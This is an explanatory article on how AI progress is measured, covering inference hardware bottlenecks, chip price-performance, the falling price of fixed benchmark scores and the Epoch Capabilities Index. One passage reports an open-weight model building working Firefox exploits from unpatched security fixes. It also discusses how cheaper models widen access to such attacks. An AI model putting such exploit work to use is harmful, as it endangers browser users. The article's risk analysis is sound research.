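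The effect is greatest in inference, the running of a finished model. To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. On a chip that reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

time to read the parameters = (7 × 10¹⁰) / (3.5 × 10¹²) = 20 milliseconds

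time for the arithmetic = (2 × 7 × 10¹⁰) / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would save almost nothing. Companies get around this by answering many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 290 users. But the chip also has to store data about the earlier part of each conversation, and its memory may fill up with far fewer users. A large model has to be split over many chips, which then wait for one another. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore describes hardware by four properties: computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronize.

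AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, make this worse. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that agents repeatedly return to the same long conversations. The stored data can outgrow a chip's fast memory, so the system has to move it to slower memory or other machines and back.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) to capture these limits. It rates AI chips for inference on their memory and the communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with chip sales data and compares this growth in the capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing capacity. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, presumably in large part because newer systems have better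 memory and faster links. Measuring only FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

The index is more relevant than a count of operations but less stable. An operation is the same whatever it is used for, while an estimate of agent capacity depends on assumptions about how agents work, such as how long their conversations are. If agents change, Epoch AI will have to revise the index or let it describe an outdated kind of work. Nordhaus faced the same choice with adding machines.

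Another approach is to measure the speed that chips achieve in practice. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. The benchmark replaces the text with invented text but keeps the length of each message, the pauses between steps and the helper agents that work in parallel. Each valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, and the results include the cost and energy per token.

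Achieved speed depends heavily on software, however. According to the investment firm Wing VC, AMD's MI355X chip produced 192 tokens a second with the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to a piece of open-source software. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (Wing VC, 2026) also cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which Nvidia's B200 ran 4.4 times as fast in a rack of 72 linked chips as in an ordinary server with eight. A long series of achieved speeds would mix hardware and software progress. Peak speed avoids this problem, but it can be far from the speed a buyer gets.

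### Computing power sold

The total computing power sold depends on how much buyers spend as well as on computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold.

These are sales figures. The total computing capacity of all AI chips has grown faster, by Epoch AI's estimate about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, partly because that period includes the surge of 2023. Neither figure shows how many chips are running, since some new ones do not yet have a data center and some old ones have worn out. Counting chips would also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while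 their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

Most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. In the data behind the price-performance series, quarterly spending rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, from under $4 billion to $60 billion, while computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power bought per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and price-performance accounts for a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending also drove most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, which, multiplied by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance, gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. If investors lost interest in AI, the growth in computing power could slow sharply even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

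### Who can afford how much

Cheaper computation lets more people do what only a few could afford before. If rents fell at the same rate as chip prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs about $140 million at the assumed rent would cost $14 million in 5.8 years, a sum that many more companies, universities and criminal groups could raise. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, the cost of training a model of the same ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold in a year and a half. Almost three-quarters of that fall would come from better algorithms, which the hardware series does not measure.

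An average price also does not show who can buy at that price. In late 2024, the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China under US export rules, supplied about a third as much computing power per dollar as the H100. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A country or group that cannot get the best chips may gain little when the average improves.

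The larger weakness of computing power per dollar is that it does not measure what the computation can do. Bogaart and colleagues also report an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the weaknesses from security patches that had not yet reached users. Hardware trends suggest that the same computation will cost about $450 two years later. But nobody could have used those trends to predict that a model would become able to carry out such an attack, which matters far more than the later fall in price.

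The number of AI agents that the world's chips could run also depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Li's estimate, based on memory, that chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, far faster than chips alone could explain.

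Hardware price-performance is a fairly stable measure because dollars can be adjusted for inflation and the series has no ceiling, but its unit needs checking as number formats change and memory becomes more important than arithmetic. It shows the cost of a fixed amount of peak computation more clearly than the cost of useful work. It is indirectly relevant to risk because it helps show how quickly a known danger comes within reach of people with less money, but it doesn't help anticipate new dangers.

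## The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

Better chips explain only a small part of how fast AI has become cheaper to use. To measure the whole fall, researchers fix a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and follow the price. Developers usually charge per million tokens, with one rate for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes, so

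cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, early 2025) compared prices per million tokens without accounting for how many tokens each model needs. In its data, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023. The table shows the cheapest model that scored at least as high at later dates.

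| Date | Cheapest model at 33% or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price of reaching the fixed score fell about 310-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to Phi 4, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line to all six points, and that line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

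This kind of series combines a price with a benchmark score. The price is on a ratio scale and can keep falling without reaching a limit, while the benchmark is used only to determine which models qualify. Researchers can therefore still track the price of reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond, even though that test is saturated. But the series still has the benchmark's other problems, such as leaked questions, and it can't track any ability beyond the test's ceiling.

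### Thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI's larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, September 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measures the cost of answering the questions, not just the price per token. For each score and date, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reached the score.

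In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after four quarters is 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079 times the original, or about a thirteenth. It halves every 3.3 months, while the price of a fixed amount of chip computing power takes about 1.7 years to halve. They estimate that the price has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. They add that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that readers should not take the figures as exact.

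The rates behind the average differ widely. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on the mathematics problems. They fell fastest for levels of performance that models had only just reached.

| Age of the performance level | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Average over all ages | 47% | 13-fold | 11 months |
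| Two years | 32% | 4.7-fold | 18 months |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a certain level of ability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. Whatever the cause, the 13-fold rate is a poor forecast for any particular ability, because it understates the price decline for one that appeared last month and overstates it for one that has been around for two years.

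Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. They call this model o3, but the date fits the smaller o3-mini, since o3 came out in April. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Running all 198 questions once would have cost about $59 with the older model and 8 cents with the newer one.

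In this example, the price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than average. At the average rate, it would have fallen 47-fold in 18 months, to about 0.6 cents.

### Record scores cost more each year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price fell more slowly, by roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, from Epoch AI's records, by prices from archived web pages. They then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with the same score. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

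| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The coding estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on these benchmarks grew between 3- and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because one tracks the price of a fixed score and the other tracks the price of the highest score available. A score that costs $1 a question this year might cost 10 cents next year, while next year's record costs $5. Record-setting models tend to be larger and to write much longer chains of reasoning, which can outweigh a lower price per token. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high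 setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did when cost could vary. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and coding, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

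The philosopher Toby Ord sees such running costs as a lasting burden, because users pay them every time they use the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last long, because the price of any given capability falls quickly. The evidence supports this reply for users who need a fixed level of ability, but those who always need the best available model may keep paying more.

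### Why the estimates differ

Published rates for the annual fall run from less than twofold to 900-fold.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to answer the questions at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark, at equal scores | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |

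Part of the gap depends on whether price is measured per token or per answer. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a question, and a new one charges $1 but reasons for 20,000 tokens. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of an answer has doubled from 1 cent to 2. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than those in Epoch AI's early-2025 study. Their data also start later, when the market may have been past its fastest changes, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

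Some series cover only a few months, which explains the most extreme figures. Epoch AI's rate of 900-fold per year matches its trend line for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That line rests on four models released within seven months of each other. The price per million tokens fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in that time, and the annual rate assumes that the fall continued at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that it was less clear whether the fastest declines would last. Its lowest rate, 9-fold per year, matches its trend line for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test, and that line covers a year and a half.

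A study that includes many recent record scores will also report a faster average price decline than one that follows older score levels. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. This fits Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest at first, since the highest bands are also the newest.

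A different method gives a much lower rate. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices for hundreds of models to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. It fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable choices in the calculation gave rates from 1.4- to 2.4-fold. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, and two months with important releases accounted for half of it.

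Zhu's figure is lower partly because it covers all models on sale, many of which are poor value. But even the cheapest models above two fixed levels of ability, the median and the top-quarter cutoff of the market in January 2025, became only 1.6 and 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. Neither level was a new record. A list price per token also excludes the savings from models that need fewer tokens, whereas Emberson and Roodman's method includes them. Zhu concludes that the 13-fold estimate cannot be tested with the available data on tokens per task, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

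A company that keeps using the same model saves very little. To get close to a 13-fold fall in price, it has to keep switching to the cheapest model that is still good enough, and its work has to resemble the benchmark.

### Prices below cost

AI companies may sell access at a loss to win customers. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr argues that investors' money therefore accounts for part of the fall in price, and that the curve would be flatter if it included the companies' losses.

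A constant subsidy would not change the rate, however. If companies always charged half of what an answer costs them, prices and costs would fall at the same pace. If costs fell fivefold a year and prices fell 13-fold, companies that began by charging the full cost would have to be charging less than 6% of it after three years. Subsidies on that scale seem unlikely across a whole market, but smaller ones could still make the rate too high.

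Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a partial check. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the computing costs, and they have less reason to sell at a loss. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold for all best-value models. They attribute the difference to growing competition and separate out the gain from cheaper chips, which leaves better algorithms as the largest factor:

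1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) ≈ 5.3

In mathematics, competition accounts for a factor of 2.5, so falling profit margins or growing subsidies may have played a larger part there. The split depends heavily on which models are included. When the researchers included open-weight models that were poor value, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, which would leave none of the decline to attribute to better algorithms.

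Buyers may also pay less than the list price. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate discounts and that developers charge less for text a model has already processed or for work that can wait. Public records do not show whether these discounts have grown, so actual prices may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices.

### Models tuned to the test

A cheap model can qualify for the series without the ability the score is supposed to represent. If it reaches 75% on GPQA Diamond partly by memorizing leaked questions, the price of that score may drop even though no cheaper model has the skill of the model it replaces in the series.

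Zhu's study gives an idea of how much this could matter. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on its ability scale behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the annual fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold in the version of the calculation that treats the ability estimates as exact. The size of the error would not carry over to a fixed-score series, which doesn't depend on the distances between models as Zhu's index does. But a fixed-score price trend could still contain a large error even when the ranking of models looks sound.

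Searching for the cheapest model makes the problem worse because it selects models that are unusually good at one test for their price. In Epoch AI's early-2025 data, the small model Phi 4 is the last and cheapest entry in 9 of the 21 series, all of them in science, mathematics or coding. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two in their summary, when they included all models instead of only the best-value ones. They think this is because developers also optimize for other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test.

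### Levels that are too new or too old

The start of a series depends on when companies happen to release their models. If a company releases an expensive model in May and a cheaper version with the same score in June, the price seems to collapse within a month, but if it releases both on the same day, the series starts at the lower price. Release timing matters less as a series gets longer, but by then the benchmark score is an old one and the price of reaching it is falling more slowly.

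The price of reaching a very low score is hard to track because weak models can reach it by luck. GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond is eight points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the standard error on 198 questions is more than three points. If researchers test dozens of cheap models, some of the weaker ones will probably reach 33% by chance, and the cheapest of those will set the price. A score near the middle of the range, which several models pass by a clear margin, gives a more reliable price trend.

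### The cost of a finished job

Unlike benchmark questions, most work has no answer key. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, who writes as Mira, points out that the benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries, software to check the results, and the person who approves the work before anyone uses it. Mira expects the full price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

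Simple arithmetic supports this. If half of all attempts succeed, and each attempt costs $1 for the model and $5 for a person to check it, a finished job costs $12 on average:

cost per finished job = (model cost + checking cost) / share of attempts that succeed

If the model becomes 13 times cheaper and nothing else changes, the job still costs about $10.15. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% at the model's original price would lower the cost to $6.67, so reliability matters more than further price cuts for this kind of work.

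Nobody has measured this series well yet. Zhu tried to estimate the price of completed tasks, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The estimated price rose or fell depending on the method, and every estimate was compatible with no change. Zhu therefore withdrew the result on tasks that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

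Some work has no price to track because no tested model does it well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The same models could answer many benchmark questions for a fraction of a cent.

Checking work is cheap when a computer can do it, for example by running a program's tests. Some harmful uses can be checked this way too. An attacker trying to break into a web browser can run each attempt on a private copy and see whether it works, without paying an expert to review it. The price of such an attack may therefore fall nearly as fast as the benchmark price, while legal or medical work that needs human approval becomes cheaper much more slowly.

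### How quickly a capability spreads

A price series is most useful for assessing dangerous capabilities that models already have. If a harmful task costs $10,000 in computing when a model first manages it, only well-funded groups are likely to try it often. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the task would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. With a fivefold annual fall, it would still cost $400 after two years. Governments could use such estimates to judge how long they have to fix vulnerable software or make other preparations before many more people can afford the same attack.

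Lower prices also let people make more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. A budget that pays for 10 attempts gives a 10% chance of at least one success. If the price falls 13-fold, the same budget pays for 130 attempts and the chance rises to 73%, although the model is no more capable than before.

Who sells the cheapest model also matters. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears because leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. But in Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and medium prices were open-weight, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores. A company can block a dangerous user from a model that runs on its own servers, but not from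 one that people have already downloaded, so a low price may mean fewer safeguards as well as more users.

Like computing power per dollar, the series does not predict new capabilities. In March 2023 no model on the market could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at any price, and the falling price of lower scores did not show when that would change. The rising cost of record scores suggests that governments and large companies will often be the first to use a new ability, but it does not show what that ability will be.

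The price of reaching a fixed score is a fairly stable measure when the score is in the middle of a benchmark's range and the test questions have not leaked, and it can remain usable after the benchmark saturates. It is easy to interpret as the cost of answering test questions, but much harder to interpret as the cost of useful work. A single annual rate of decline also hides how strongly the decline depends on how long ago models first reached that score. The price is highly relevant to the spread of a known danger, particularly where a computer can check the result, but it provides almost no information about dangers that no model can yet cause.

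## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The price of reaching a fixed score provides no information about models far above it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale, so researchers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The method, which Ho and colleagues described in December 2025, applies the logistic curve explained earlier to all the benchmarks at once. It uses a table of scores to estimate every model's ability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope (the steepness of its curve), without using release dates or training compute.

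### How shared tests link old models to new ones

Suppose researchers have the following scores for three models, and nobody gave the newest model the easy test.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | 12% |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% |
| 2025 model | Not tested | 73% |

The logistic curve can be turned around so that the score is on one side and the unknown numbers are on the other:

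slope × (ability − difficulty) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88%, −2 for 12%, −1 for 27% and 1 for 73%.

As a starting point, let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The 2023 model then has an ability of 0 and the 2024 model an ability of 2. On the hard test they are at −2 and −1. A difference of 2 in ability produces a difference of 1 on this test, so its slope is 0.5. Its difficulty is 4, because 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2. The 2025 model is at 1 on the hard test, so its ability is 6, because 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. The easy test would not have helped to find this, since a model with an ability of 6 should score 99.8% on it.

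The 2025 model's estimated ability depends heavily on old results. If the 2023 model had scored 9% on the hard test instead of 12%, the estimate for the 2025 model would be 5 instead of 6, even though its own score is the same. Luck could easily cause a three-point difference on a test of 198 questions. If the 2023 model had never taken the hard test, nobody would know that test's slope, and the 2025 model's ability could be any number above 2.

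Real data contain many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces every score exactly, so their program searches for the set with the smallest total squared error.

### What a point means

The starting point in the example was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the old common-sense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* confirms that this rule, in place since the launch, still applies, though the organization may revisit the two reference points as it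 adds models and benchmarks.

One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between the two reference models. They are 0.84 units apart on the paper's own scale, so one unit on that scale is about 24 ECI points.

A reader can make a value concrete by using the curves to calculate the expected score on a particular test. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

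| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI has a steeper slope than WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

A model's actual score on a benchmark can be far from the score its index value predicts. In Epoch AI's early index values, from late 2025, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4.1 mini were within about a point of one another, but they scored 9%, 31% and 45% on the mock AIME. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They consider this weak evidence that companies train for different strengths, which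 a single number cannot show.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the scores of reasoning models and other models, using only those that set a record for their type when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models and by 6 points a year for the 10 other models.

| Model | Release | ECI on September 1, 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
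| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In 2024, scores jumped and also began to rise faster. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already almost five points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The slower line stops in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The figure of 6 points a year therefore describes an earlier period, not a current group of slower-improving models.

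The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, which equals about five months of progress at the current rate. Three other models scored within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5 in September 2026, so their order was uncertain. Intervals also widen with distance from the two reference models. For example, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, scored 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

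Forecasts are more uncertain still, because new records scatter around the line. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on 500 resampled versions of its data and allowed for this scatter. Its line reached 168.8 on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval for a new record from 165.2 to 175.0. Even if the trend is accurate, a forecast for a given day can be off by several months of progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated a single trend of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, for all record-setting models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67 units. When they refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54, so the overall pace does not depend on a few particular tests. Including models from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42, but only a handful of those models have enough scores.

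### Looking for an acceleration

A single scale could give early warning if AI progress suddenly sped up, for example because AI had begun automating AI research. To find out how early, Ho and colleagues created artificial data in which the pace of progress changed on a known date. They gave each imaginary model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and fitted the scale as usual. Then they fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

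With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. In data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, it would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 such situations. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

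In the real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold the team had set. The break came some months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but the estimated date could easily be off by a few months because so few models set records.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index for the same purpose. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen earlier model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Few scores link its internal tests to the public ones, so its values are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. Most of the tests were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview,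 so its score is less certain, and detecting a recent acceleration depends most on the newest model's score.

### The supply of harder tests

The ECI has no maximum, but a model's value becomes imprecise if the model gets almost everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4 points.

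The error grows because the curve's steepness, which is proportional to s(1 − s), falls near the ends of the range. If scores are equally noisy everywhere, the error in ability is 5.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%. Epoch AI assumes that scores are less noisy near the ends, which lowers the ratio to 2.3. Either way, the index needs new tests that are hard enough for the best models.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The list includes real freelance projects and METR's time horizons, so the ECI and the time-horizon series are no longer fully independent. The scale is least certain for new tests. When every model does badly on a test, all its scores are on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the test's difficulty.

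The choice of benchmarks also affects what the scale measures. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any questions. Companies may also train for popular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading companies publish their results with those on which they don't. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

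### Revisions of past values

The index calculates all values jointly, so a new score can change the values of models that nobody has retested. Changes to the rules can also change them. The table compares some early values, for the highest reasoning setting listed, with those from September 2026.

| Model | ECI in late 2025 | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
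| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of both o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the early values but behind both a year later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more than four points, equivalent to nearly four months of progress at the current rate. Part of the reason may be that Epoch AI originally gave each reasoning setting its own value and now takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all settings.

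Finding mistakes in a test can change past values too. Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses and for questions known to be faulty. It found errors in 43% of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers, so the highest possible score is 57%, and a raw score of 25% counts as 44%. Using the raw scores would have placed models too low on the scale or the test too high.

The reference models' scores are fixed, so any change in the estimated distance between them changes the other models' scores instead. Suppose a refit reduced the underlying distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10% and changed nothing else. Their scores would stay at 130 and 150, so every other distance would grow by 11% in points. Claude Fable 5 would rise from 162.5 to 163.9, and the trend would rise from 14 to almost 16 points a year.

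On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method. The old method found the single best-fitting set of numbers and estimated the uncertainty by resampling. The new method is Bayesian. It starts from broad assumptions about what values are possible and uses the scores to work out how plausible each combination is. A model's ECI is now the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The new method also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so an erratic test has less influence than a consistent one. Researchers can now directly calculate the probability that one model is ahead of another.

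The change affected which models receive an ECI, as well as the error bars. A model used to need any four benchmark scores, but it now needs four between 10% and 90% after the adjustments for guessing and faulty questions. A model that scored 95% on every test would have no ECI until someone tested it on harder ones. Because the averages come from a new formula, a model's ECI can also change even if its benchmark scores do not. The trend of 14 points a year comes from data that Epoch AI collected on September 1, before the change, so adding newer values to that line would mix two methods.

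The index can still be used for long comparisons, but a single published value is not a permanent record. Someone comparing 2023 with 2030 should use one version of the whole series, calculated in 2030, and keep the underlying scores so that others can recalculate it.

### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the equal steps come from the formula, not the models.

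Simple arithmetic illustrates their argument. Replacing every ability C with 2^(C/10), and rewriting the formula to convert the new number back before predicting a score, leaves every prediction unchanged. But 130, 140 and 150 become 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768, so the second step is twice as large as the first. Steady growth of 14 points a year becomes exponential growth of 2.6-fold a year, and no benchmark score can show which description is right, because both versions predict the same scores.

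One answer is that the ECI's formula is simpler, because it gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape and only shifts or stretches it. Requiring a single shape rules out the exponential version and leaves only the choice of zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. However, the data do not show which shape is right, since Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve. In the example with three models, the logistic curve puts the 2025 model twice as far above the 2024 model as that model is above the 2023 one. The straight line puts it about three times as far, because the two gaps on the hard test are 46 and 15 percentage points.

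So there is weak support for the strict claim that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. The better defense of the ECI is that many conclusions don't depend on this claim. Stretching the scale unevenly would not change the order of the models, or the finding that a later model matched an earlier one with less training compute.

A sudden change of pace also remains visible if the scale is stretched smoothly. The best models just before and just after the 2024 break had nearly the same ability, so smooth stretching would multiply both rates by nearly the same factor and leave their ratio at about two. But the right choice of scale could turn a gradual acceleration over many years into a straight line or even a slowdown.

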